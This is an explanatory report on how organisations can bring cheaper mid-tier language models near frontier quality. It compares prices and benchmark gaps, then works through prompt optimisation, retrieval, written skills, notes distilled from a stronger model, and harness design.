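# Bringing mid-tier language models near frontier quality for specialised work

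## Mid-tier and frontier models, and the distance between them

A large language model is a computer program that learns to process and produce text from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Organisations use these models to draft documents, write software, search records and carry out multi-step tasks. A handful of companies own the best models and charge several times as much for them as for somewhat weaker ones. An insurer assessing claims or a law firm reviewing contracts may therefore try to adapt a cheaper model to do that one job about as well as the best model on the market. Whether this is realistic depends on how large the initial gap between the two models is and what causes it.

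### How a language model works

Models handle text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. *Pricing*, Anthropic's price list for its Claude models, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper at about 125,000. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The numbers it uses in this calculation are its parameters, and a large model has hundreds of billions or more.

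Training sets a model's parameters in two stages. During pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, and the developer's software adjusts the parameters after each batch to reduce the errors. The pretrained model has a command of language, many facts and some ability to reason, but it has not yet been trained to give useful answers. In post-training, developers train it on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

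Inference means running the finished model. Its parameters no longer change, and the user pays for input and output tokens. The model usually runs inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools such as a search engine or a code editor, manages its input text and runs its steps in order.

### What counts as frontier and as mid-tier

A frontier model is one of the best-performing models publicly available at a given date. A mid-tier model is clearly below the frontier in general test scores and in price. The date matters because newer models raise the frontier. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the best models in September 2026, with 32.4% on a programming test called FrontierCode 2.0, but by November its successor, Fable 5.2, had 49.1%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

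In December 2026, the frontier consists of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 models. None of them leads on every benchmark. In Anthropic's own comparison, Gemini 4 Carbon scores eight points below Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode 2.0 but beats it on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%.

Many mid-tier models are cheaper models from the companies that make frontier ones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, described an earlier Sol as mid-priced and a third model, Luna, as lower tier. Other mid-tier models are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters, run them and train them further. The leading examples are Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Amazon's Ergo.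 Being able to train a model independently matters more now that OpenAI has closed its own service for fine-tuning (further training on a customer's data) to new users, as OpenAI's *Flagship models* notes.

The gap between mid-tier and frontier models can be small on some tasks. According to OpenAI's figures, reported in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol scored within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 at about a fifth of the cost. An organisation whose work resembles that test may have no gap worth closing, and should check before spending money on adaptation.

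Mid-tier models can also be very large. Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ergo has 1.1 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which split much of the network into parts and use only a few of them for each token. According to TrustList's *Ergo*, the model has 256 such parts, of which eight are active at a time along with one that is always on, so it uses 55 billion parameters for each token. All 1.1 trillion must still be available, and even the smallest download is 626 gigabytes, too large for an ordinary office computer to run.

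### The distance in time

One way to measure the gap is by how long ago frontier models first performed as well as the weaker model does now. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a general score that allows comparison of models across several years. He defined an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high.

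On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

These lags grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and 29 days later it was 93, though the model hadn't changed. The lag at release is the better measure of how fast open-weight developers catch up, while the current lag matters more to a buyer choosing today. Neither is a forecast of when an open-weight model will reach 368. Raschka points out that companies may have had stronger models in private well before they sold them.

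Other measurements show similar or somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. The figures will have changed since, but the difference between public and private tests is important here because an organisation's own work is much more like a private test. One explanation for the difference, given by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, is that developers can raise a public score by building many practice tasks that closely imitate the test.

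Researchers have found that the gap between mid-tier and frontier models opens and closes in cycles. A frontier company releases a new kind of model and jumps ahead, and then other companies work out how it was done. In the current cycle, which centres on models working as agents on long tasks, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, roughly half the time it took to catch up in the previous cycle.

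Percentages are harder to interpret, and of little use to a buyer, because they depend on where the scale begins and how hard the tests are. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and proprietary models at 3%. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is about 8% below Fable 5.2, a gap that corresponds to three months.

### The distance in price

Companies charge per million tokens, and output costs more than input. The table gives standard list prices in early December 2026, taken from the price pages of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Cloud. The price for Ergo on Amazon's cloud service comes from TrustList, and Luna's price, from September, comes from Franzen. The last column shows the cost of 50,000 input tokens and 15,000 output tokens, the amounts in Anthropic's example of an hour-long coding session.

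| Model | Company | Input ($ per million) | Output ($ per million) | Example session (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 8.00 | 40.00 | 100 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 8.00 | 40.00 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.00 | 20.00 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 4.00 | 20.00 | 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | 2.00 | 10.00 | 25 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 2.00 | 10.00 | 25 |
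| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 1.50 | 7.50 | 18.8 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1.00 | 3.00 | 9.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.3 |

Sonnet and Sol cost a quarter as much as the same companies' top models, and Haiku and Luna cost an eightieth as much. Haiku's price is five times higher for prompts above 100,000 tokens. Prices are falling quickly, and special offers distort them. For example, Google sold Gemini 4 Carbon at half price until the end of November.

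The cost of a finished task depends on how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each token. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have identical standard rates, but according to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. If that is right, most of the difference in cost must come from the number of tokens each model used. Sol, at a quarter of the price per token, saves nothing on a job where it needs four times as many tokens to get an acceptable result.

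### The distance in task success

An organisation ultimately wants to know how often a model completes its tasks. When Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December, it published results on public tests and on private tasks from its own businesses, ranging from retail to chip design. It had kept the private tasks out of Ergo's training data. The figures below are percentages of tasks solved in a single attempt. DeepSWE is a public test of software engineering, and Terminal-Bench Science is a public test of scientific work on a computer.

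| Model | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench Science | Amazon's private tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.3 | 61.2 | 85.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.2 | 67.9 | 80.8 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Ergo | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |

The two open-weight models are ahead by three to seven points on DeepSWE but behind by 15 to 27 on Amazon's own tasks. The reversal could come from practice on tasks that imitate the public test or from a real difference between the kinds of work, and the scores aren't enough to tell which. The deficit is more believable because Amazon chose the tasks itself and had every reason to make Ergo look good. The comparison also leaves out Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the gap to the actual frontier in December was probably larger.

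A lead of two or three points in a benchmark table means little, because it can come from how the tester set up the run. Amazon measured 61.2% for Opus 5.5 on Terminal-Bench Science, while Anthropic reports 58.7%.

### How to measure success

Solving a task at a single attempt is the simplest case of pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task is correct. If a model solves a task with probability *p* and its attempts are independent, then

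pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

In practice, a researcher records *n* attempts at each task, counts the *c* correct ones, and calculates 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of possible groups of *k* attempts that contain no correct attempt. The researcher then averages the results over the tasks.

The measure separates two kinds of weakness that look the same at one attempt. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each task on any attempt, its pass@1 is 60% and its pass@5 is 99%. A model that always solves the same 60% of tasks and never solves the rest scores 60% on both. However, a high pass@5 is only useful in practice to an organisation with a checker, which can be a test, program, model or person that can pick out the good attempt.

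Much professional work has no single correct answer, so experts write a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain. The mean rubric score is the average share of items that the answers meet. The all-pass rate is much stricter, because it counts only the tasks on which the answer meets every item. If each task has 20 items and a model has an independent 95% chance of meeting each one, its mean rubric score is 95% and its all-pass rate is 36%. The all-pass rate is the relevant measure for work such as a claims letter that goes out without review.

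Rubrics do not capture everything that readers value. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 has a higher rubric score than Opus 5.5 (66.1% against 61.2%) in Anthropic's table. But Opus 5.5, at half the price, has a slightly higher Elo rating, which is based on head-to-head comparisons.

Gap recovered expresses what an adaptation has achieved. It is the adapted model's gain over its base model, the one the organisation started from, divided by the frontier model's lead over that base:

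gap recovered = (adapted − base) / (frontier − base).

Suppose the base model has a mean rubric score of 52%, the frontier model 82% and the adapted model 73%. The adaptation has recovered 21 of 30 points, or 70% of the gap. Now suppose their all-pass rates are 10%, 40% and 19%. By that measure, the adaptation has recovered only 9 of 30 points, or 30%. A claim to have closed most of the gap is therefore incomplete without the measure used. The percentage recovered exceeds 100% when the adapted model outscores the frontier model, and it is unstable when the original gap is only a few points.

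### Five ways to fall short

An insurer might want a model to decide whether its policies cover particular cases of water damage. The model may lack facts, because the policy wording and the customer's file were never in its training data. It may also lack the procedure. An experienced adjuster confirms that the policy was in force before looking into the cause of the leak, but nobody has given the model that instruction. Finally, it may lack the firm's standards for good work. An accurate letter can still fail because it runs to three pages or leaves open a question that the firm expects its adjusters to decide.

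A model can also be unreliable in execution. It is capable of every step, but in one run out of five it misreads a date or omits an exclusion that it noted earlier. Or it may not reason well enough for the task. When three clauses interact and one partly cancels another, it fails every time, even when given all the documents and an explicit procedure.

These shortfalls call for different remedies, and simple trials can distinguish many of them. If the errors disappear once the policy wording is in the prompt, the model was missing facts. If ten attempts at the same claim yield seven good letters, the model can do the job, but not reliably. If all ten attempts fail even with everything supplied, that suggests a lack of ability, though a mistake in the instructions would produce the same result.

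### Two explanations of the gap

The first explanation for the shortfall is that the mid-tier model has enough general ability for the job but lacks data (the organisation's documents, procedures and standards) and a harness (software that keeps it on task). If so, gap recovered should keep rising as the organisation supplies more of these. An adapted mid-tier model could overtake an unadapted frontier model, and models of different sizes should perform similarly after the same adaptation.

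The rival explanation is a capacity ceiling, a limit set by a model's size and original training that later adaptation cannot raise. If this is correct, adaptation would bring quick gains that then level off at a point that depends on the base model. Hard cases would stay unsolved however many attempts the model made, and a frontier model given the same adaptation would move ahead again.

Both explanations predict early gains, so neither a good first result nor a win over an unadapted frontier model is enough to decide between them. They can be distinguished by how the mid-tier model's performance changes as data and effort increase, how it does on the hardest cases, and how a stronger model does with the same help.

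The evidence from comparing current models is suggestive but mixed. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5 on their combined tests, yet they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to the limits of the tests and partly to Anthropic's better products around the model, which supports the harness as an explanation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which shows that size alone does not put a model at the frontier. This does not rule out a ceiling, because the ceiling also depends on original training, and the makers of the leading proprietary models do not usually publish parameter counts for comparison.

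Both camps can agree that missing facts, procedures and standards are data problems, and that a real lack of reasoning ability would be a capacity problem. They disagree mainly about how much of the gap each accounts for, and about whether better software and practice could fix unreliable execution or whether it is a sign that the model has reached its limit.

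## Instructions, examples and reference material supplied at run time

The easiest way to give a mid-tier model the facts, procedures and standards it lacks is to put them in its input. This requires no training and takes effect from the next request, and anyone who spots a mistake in the material can correct it in a text editor. It also works with proprietary models, whose parameters customers cannot change.

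### How added text changes an answer

A model's next-token probabilities depend on its parameters, which are set in training, and on its context, which is all the text in front of it, including the instructions, any documents and the answer so far. Adding text shifts these probabilities without changing the parameters, because every layer of the network draws information from earlier tokens into its calculation for the current one. Suppose an insurer's prompt includes a rule excluding leaks that the customer ignored for more than 30 days. If the file describes a leak ignored for six weeks, the model becomes more likely to refuse the claim.

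Researchers call this in-context learning, although the model keeps nothing afterwards, so the customer has to send the text and pay for it with every request. At Claude Sonnet 5.5's price of $2 per million input tokens, 2,000 tokens of instructions add 0.4 cents to each call, and an agent may make dozens of calls to finish one task. Discounts for text the provider has stored from an earlier request reduce this cost.

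The model still has to apply the added text with the reasoning ability it already has.

### Instructions and examples written by people

Most organisations start by asking an expert to write down how to do the job. An insurer's instructions might give the order of checks, the maximum length of a letter and the cases that need a senior adjuster. Examples of finished letters help with tone and judgement that are hard to state as rules.

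The best-known early success was Medprompt, a method that Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published in 2023. They used it to answer medical exam questions with GPT-4, a general model. For each question, their software found similar questions and showed GPT-4 worked solutions that GPT-4 itself had written earlier. It then asked the question several times with the answer options in different orders and took a majority vote. GPT-4 scored 90.2% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, against 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medical data.

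That result was soon out of date. In 2024 Nori's group found that OpenAI's o1-preview, trained to reason at length before answering, scored about 96% without Medprompt, and that adding examples tended to make it worse. The model had already learned the step-by-step reasoning that Medprompt drew out with examples. GPT-4 was also a frontier model when Medprompt was tested, so its results with Medprompt are little evidence of whether prompting can lift a weaker one. The instructions that still help are mostly specific to an organisation, because general training doesn't teach a model a particular insurer's rules.

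Hand-written instructions are not enough when experts can recognise the right answer more easily than they can explain it. Gibson and Elmalaha, in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*, describe a classifier that screens content for breaches of Airbnb's policy on transparent pricing. Off-the-shelf small models often missed the subtle distinctions in tasks like this. They compare prompting to writing sandwich instructions for a stubborn reader who can always find a way to misapply them, and they chose fine-tuning instead. The investment firm Bridgewater likewise found that prompting stopped improving results before they reached its target.

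### Letting a program improve the instructions

The simplest way to automate the work is to ask a language model to rewrite the instructions. In *Tau² Benchmark*, the software company Quesma ran GPT-5 mini twice on each of 20 simulated telephone-company support cases, and 55% of the runs succeeded. After Claude rewrote the instructions, the success rate rose by 22%. If that is a relative gain, it amounts to about five more successes in 40 runs, which could easily be luck.

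An automatic prompt optimiser goes further by reading the failures and revising the prompt over many rounds. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes one that needs a set of example tasks, a way to score the answers and a budget of trial runs.

1. Divide the example tasks into a feedback set, for learning, and a selection set, for comparing prompts. Score the starting prompt on every task in the selection set.
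2. Choose one prompt from the pool of candidates, which at first contains only the starting prompt.
3. Run it on a few tasks from the feedback set. Record the model's reasoning, its use of tools, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message or a list of failed rubric items.
4. Give this record to a language model and ask it to work out what went wrong and write a better prompt.
5. Run the new prompt on the same few tasks. If the average score rises, score the prompt on the whole selection set and add it to the pool. Otherwise discard it.
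6. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out, then keep the prompt with the best average on the selection set.

The choice in step 2 strongly affects the result. Suppose prompt A has the best average, but only prompt B handles claims involving two policies. An optimiser that always revised A would lose what B had gained. GEPA therefore keeps prompts that achieve the best score on at least one task, drops any that another prompt beats overall, and picks at random among the rest, favouring those that lead on more tasks. With Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points on four benchmarks, compared with 6.1 points from always revising the prompt with the best average.

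One of the resulting prompts began as a single line asking for a search query and grew to about a page. The final version included guidance to use the second search to find whatever the first had missed. For example, if the first document gave the population of a parish but the question was about the wider region, the model should search for the region.

Across six benchmarks, GEPA raised the average score of Qwen3 8B from 45.2% to 54.9% and that of GPT-4.1 mini from 53.0% to 65.2%. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3 8B to only 48.9% with 24,000 trial runs per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GEPA also did better than an optimiser that supplied worked examples along with instructions, and its prompts were up to nine times shorter. In the earlier Medprompt, by contrast, good examples produced much of the improvement.

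The gains varied widely between tasks, however. GPT-4.1 mini went from 38% to 69% on questions that require facts from several documents, but only from 47.8% to 52.7% on a test of following precise instructions. On competition mathematics, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 27.3% to 32.0% with GEPA and to 38.0% with reinforcement learning. This is roughly what one would expect if text is better at supplying a missing procedure than at supplying reasoning ability. Both models date from 2025 and are weak by current standards. Agrawal and colleagues also did not run a frontier model on the same six benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the gap to the frontier the prompts closed.

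Prompts developed on one model can also improve another. Prompts that GEPA developed on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 mini itself. About three-quarters of the benefit carried over, and the rest seems to have come from fitting the text to the particular model.

Prompts can also make a model less accurate. Agrawal and colleagues ran the search in reverse, looking for harmless-looking additions that would lower the score. They found a prompt with irrelevant facts about honey and the Nile that cut GPT-5 mini's accuracy on competition mathematics from 76% to 10%. In most of its responses, the model printed the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of its answer. An organisation should therefore test even small edits on cases that weren't used to write them.

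Several people have used the same idea to compare a cheaper model with a more expensive one. In *Teach Your Agents What You Know (Part 2)*, the blogger kevins981 (2025) analysed the failures of GPT-5 mini on simulated airline support and adjusted its context to prevent them. Success rates rose by 10 to 17%, and the adapted model did better than GPT-5.2 with the original context, which had not been adjusted to prevent GPT-5.2's own failures.

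Nambiar (2026), in *Matching a Frontier Model at 7% of the Inference Cost*, applied the idea to a banking benchmark. Different models can make different mistakes with the same prompt, so Nambiar adapted the instructions to each model and tested the results on held-out tasks at three budget settings. One configuration also sent difficult situations to a larger model, so its results cannot be attributed to better instructions alone. The 7% in the title covers the full cost of running the models but excludes developer time. The method depends on a way to distinguish successful runs from failed ones.

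Developer time could easily be the largest expense at low volumes. If a frontier model cost $1 per task and the adapted system cost 7 cents, the savings would cover $20,000 of developer time after about 21,500 tasks. The organisation would have to repeat some of that work when it switched models, since the new model would make different mistakes.

### Retrieval of documents

Retrieval is useful when an organisation has too many documents to put in every prompt. Typically, software divides the documents into passages and converts each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. When a question arrives, the software converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest embeddings and copies them into the context. An agent can also run several searches, changing the query as it learns more.

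Reference material supplies facts that mid-tier and frontier models both lack. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, has no more information about an insurer's unpublished policy wording than a cheap model does. But a model still has to find the right passage and act on it correctly, which is difficult even for frontier models. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) built a test of banking support in which an agent has to search about 700 documents for the relevant rules and make the correct changes to a customer's account. Frontier models succeeded in only about 25.5% of attempts in March 2026.

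Better search can make up part of the difference. Pinecone's *the ceiling was never the model* tests the company's own retrieval product, Nexus, on 97 of these banking tasks. With Nexus, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 12% and its model calls per task fell from 81.7 to 42.6, while GPT-5.5's calls fell from 60.9 to 39.4. The weaker model saved more calls, and with Nexus it needed fewer than GPT-5.5 did without it. Pinecone has an obvious interest in its title's conclusion, and the call counts alone do not support it. They show that poor retrieval wasted effort, but a model can make fewer calls and still get the answer wrong.

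Organisations can combine retrieval with training. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and Evanini (2026) trained a small model to answer banking questions from retrieved passages. They report that it costs 20 to 50 times less than GPT-4.1 and responds three to five times faster. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how the small model compares with current frontier models.

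Another experiment by Agrawal and colleagues suggests that a digest of what matters for a task can help a model more than access to the full reference text. GPT-4o wrote programs for a specialised AMD chip. On average, its programs used 4.25% of the chip's capacity for vector calculations, and 16.33% when it could look up passages from technical manuals. A single prompt produced by GEPA, which had drawn on the manuals while developing it, raised the figure to 26.85% without any lookup.

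### Written procedures

Many organisations now store such digests as skills. A skill is a folder containing a file of instructions for one type of task, sometimes with templates, reference material or small programs. To keep the context short, the harness shows the model only a brief description of each skill, and the model opens the full instructions when the skill looks relevant.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. The researchers collected 87 tasks from eight fields, ranging from finance to laboratory science, each with an automatic check of the result. Contributors supplied skills that described how to handle a class of problems without giving the answer. The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness three times on each task, with and without the skills. With the skills, the average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%, and all 18 combinations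 improved.

The table shows results for several models in the same harness, OpenHands.

| Model | Without skills (%) | With skills (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5 | 67.3 | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 32.7 | 58.4 | 25.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 26.9 | 50.1 | 23.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.5 | 47.2 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 29.9 | 41.4 | 11.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 16.0 | 20.1 | 4.1 |

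With skills, GLM 5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, overtook an unaided GPT-5.5, recovering 137% of the gap. But a company that has written good skills could give them to GPT-5.5 too, so the fairer comparison is probably with GPT-5.5 using skills. Against that, GLM 5.1 recovered 74% of the gap and finished nine points behind, which is a good result for a cheaper model.

The gains are probably somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, so the benchmark favours work where skills matter. They also did not run a control that gave models an equal amount of irrelevant text.

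It is less clear whether weaker models benefit more. *A Framework for Evaluating Agentic Skills at Scale* (2026) found gains of 5.5 to 22 points, with larger gains for smaller models. However, much of its score measures how closely a model follows the skill, which favours models that have been given the skill. In SkillsBench, where the model had to get the task right, fairly strong open-weight models gained most and the weakest model gained least. A very small model may try to follow the written steps but be unable to carry them out, which would fit a capacity ceiling.

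In an earlier version of SkillsBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills passed 27.7% of tasks, while the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.5 without them passed 22.0%. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, cites this result as evidence that skills can replace computing power. Both models failed most tasks, however, so the result does little to justify deploying either. Skills also lowered the results on 16 of 84 tasks, in one case by 39.3 points, mainly where the model already had a good method and the skill interfered with it.

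In the later version, skills also did harm on 13 of 87 tasks, often because they prescribed a heavy procedure where a simpler one would do. Compact skills added 19.0 points and standard-length ones 21.5, but comprehensive documentation added only 0.7. An insurer would probably do better to write a page about the checks that adjusters tend to miss than to upload its whole claims manual.

Asking a model to shorten an agent's instructions is risky. *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026) found that rewriting existing skills with a language model lowered success by 5.0 to 13.3 points. Unlike the model that revises prompts in GEPA, the rewriting model had received no feedback from runs. Cutting the skills with a program that kept the original sentences did not lower success, but it did not save money either. In that experiment, getting a higher success rate meant paying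 for a larger model.

Models were also poor at writing skills for themselves. Li and colleagues asked three agents, running Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write their own skills before attempting each task. Their pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. Sometimes the agent never opened the skill it had written, and sometimes the contents were confidently wrong.

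### Procedures written by a stronger model

A model may write better advice for other models if it first solves practice problems and finds out whether its answers are right. Ozdayi and Wadhwa (2026) tried this in *Artifact Distillation*, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the teacher (the stronger model that passes on its methods) and several other models as students. Distillation normally means training the student on the teacher's outputs, but here the student's parameters stay the same and it looks up written advice while working.

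For each type of task, Opus 4.5 solved 17 to 20 practice problems and wrote one or more notes after each. Every note, which Ozdayi and Wadhwa call an artifact, had an identifier, a trigger stating when it applies, and a piece of advice. In the prompt, they told Opus 4.5 that a weaker model would face different problems of the same kind, and banned names, numbers or solutions specific to the current problem from the notes. When Opus 4.5 got a problem wrong, it saw the correct answer and replaced the notes from its wrong attempt with new ones.

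The notes for each task formed a bank. Opus 4.5 also acted as a judge, reading each bank in full and rejecting notes that were duplicates, trivial, too vague to act on or tied to a single problem. It removed 74 of the 243 notes, 58 of them as duplicates. The researchers tested both the original and the cleaned banks.

The student used a bank in two steps. It first received the problem and the list of triggers, without the advice, and selected the notes that seemed useful. A new request then gave it the problem and the full text of those notes, and it wrote its answer. This keeps irrelevant advice out of the context but requires two requests.

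The four tasks came from LiveBench, a public benchmark. In word connections, the model sorts words into hidden groups, and in the spatial task it counts the pieces left after cutting up a shape. In table joining, it matches the columns of two tables when one has meaningless column names. The fourth task is competition mathematics. The table shows average scores out of 1 over five runs, using the original bank, with the cost of 1,000 problems in brackets.

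| Task | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 with bank | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.587 ($3.90) | 0.707 ($6.70) | 0.647 ($11.20) | 0.820 ($21.60) |
| Table joining | 0.498 ($2.60) | 0.675 ($8.90) | 0.698 ($10.00) | 0.797 ($21.50) |
| Word connections | 0.676 ($4.60) | 0.666 ($7.40) | 0.877 ($12.30) | 0.916 ($21.00) |
| Competition mathematics | 0.559 ($6.60) | 0.552 ($7.60) | 0.586 ($21.10) | 0.945 ($27.50) |

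Haiku 4.5 closed 52% of its gap to Opus 4.5 on the spatial task and beat Sonnet 4.5 at 60% of the cost. It closed 59% of the gap on table joining and came close to Sonnet, but its cost more than tripled, leaving a saving of only 11%. It gained nothing on word connections or mathematics.

The size of the original gap does not explain this pattern. Haiku trailed Opus by 0.24 on word connections and 0.23 on the spatial task, and the largest gap was in mathematics. Ozdayi and Wadhwa conclude that advice must apply to many cases and supply a step that the student would otherwise leave out.

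The spatial notes contained instructions to trace the boundary of every piece and count its corners. Haiku did this in 46% of answers with the notes, up from 23% without them. In table joining, Haiku on its own stopped early, finding an average of 2.2 matching columns per problem when the correct answers averaged 3.2. With the bank it found 3.2, and a larger share of its matches were correct.

The most popular note for word connections was to look for a hidden word that the others could all precede or follow. This was sound advice, but Haiku was already doing it in 87% of its answers. The mathematics notes contained techniques that were new to Haiku but too narrow, such as a way to set up coordinates for a triangle inside a circle. In 75% of runs Haiku found no note worth selecting.

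An organisation can use these conditions to predict whether written procedures will help. If an insurer's adjusters always make the same check and the model keeps skipping it, a note should work. A bank of notes will help little if each difficult claim is difficult for a different reason. *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026) similarly argues that routine business tasks suit small models because much of their difficulty is the same from one case to the next.

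The notes also helped a model from another company, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-27B, which improved from 0.730 to 0.800 across all four tasks. Nearly all of that gain came from table joining, where its score rose from 0.408 to 0.671. It had little to gain from the notes on the spatial task, since its unaided score of 0.882 was already higher than the teacher's.

Cleaning the bank reduced Haiku's average gain over the four tasks from 0.071 to 0.039. In table joining, the judge had removed three of the four notes Haiku selected most often because they all gave the same advice, to match columns by their values. With that advice repeated less, Haiku more often selected notes that contradicted each other. The judge had also tended to keep shorter notes and reject ones with concrete examples, which a weaker model may need to carry out a procedure. But Qwen's score rose slightly with the cleaned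 bank, from 0.800 to 0.818. An untidy-looking bank may therefore suit one model and not another, and the only way to find out is to test both versions.

Building a bank cost between $0.57 and $1.18. On the spatial task, Haiku with the bank cost 0.45 cents less per problem than Sonnet, so the savings covered the bank's $0.75 cost after about 170 problems. These figures exclude the work of collecting practice problems with known answers, which LiveBench provides but an insurer would have to prepare.

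The teacher, Opus 4.5, also improved when given the bank of its own notes. Its score on the spatial task rose from 0.820 to 0.900, and measured against that higher score, Haiku recovered 38% of the gap rather than 52%. On table joining, Opus gained only 0.022, so Haiku's share fell only from 59% to 55%. Cheap models may therefore catch up most on tasks where the stronger model already follows the right procedure without help.

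Ozdayi and Wadhwa used only about 30 test problems per task, all from one benchmark, and had chosen the tasks because Haiku was well behind on them. They also ran every model without extended reasoning; with it, Haiku might have found some of the missing steps on its own. Each problem took a single exchange, so the results don't show how well such a bank would work for an agent that has to choose the right advice repeatedly during a long task.

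## The software around the model

Instructions and notes are of limited use in a long task without a harness, the software that runs searches, keeps the relevant facts in the model's context and catches mistakes. An organisation can change the harness, like the prompt, without retraining the model.

### The parts of a harness

Suppose a customer claims for a ceiling ruined by a leaking pipe. The claim file holds 60 documents, and the insurer's AI agent has to decide whether the policy covers the damage, calculate the payment and write the letter. Most harnesses would run this task as a loop.

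1. The harness assembles the model's context from the instructions, the claim, a list of tools and the history so far.
2. The model outputs either a request to use a tool, such as opening the plumber's report, or a final answer.
3. The harness checks the request, runs the tool and adds the result, or an error message, to the history.
4. The cycle repeats until the model finishes or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

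Even this basic loop affects the result. A model may stop after writing that it will draft the letter. A harness that checks for the letter before closing the task can prompt the model to write it. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks. On clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 points. On questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only two to six points.

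Well-designed tools prevent some errors and make others easier to correct. If the insurer's policy lookup requires the date of the leak, it can return the wording in force on that day, so the model won't rely on last year's exclusions. *Confucius Code Agent* (Wong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) describes a programming harness from Meta and Harvard. When the model asks to replace text that isn't in the file, the harness's file editor shows the closest match and explains how to fix the request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 51% of 100 programming tasks with refined tools like this, and 44% with simple tools.

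The best set of tools depends on the model. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, varied the parts of a harness separately with four models. Ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files helped models that were poor at using a command line. The others worked well with the command line alone, which also cost less. Some harnesses save space by showing tools only when the model searches for them. When Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen3.6-35B, the model found the tools but called them incorrectly in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations. It used three times as many tokens for the same score.

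Context management keeps the text given to a model within the limit of what it can take in at once. As the history of the claim grows, the harness can replace old tool results with short placeholders and then summarise the oldest steps, while keeping the task and the latest steps word for word. This lets the model finish the letter without exceeding the limit, although a poor summary could omit the email in which the customer admits noticing the leak six weeks earlier.

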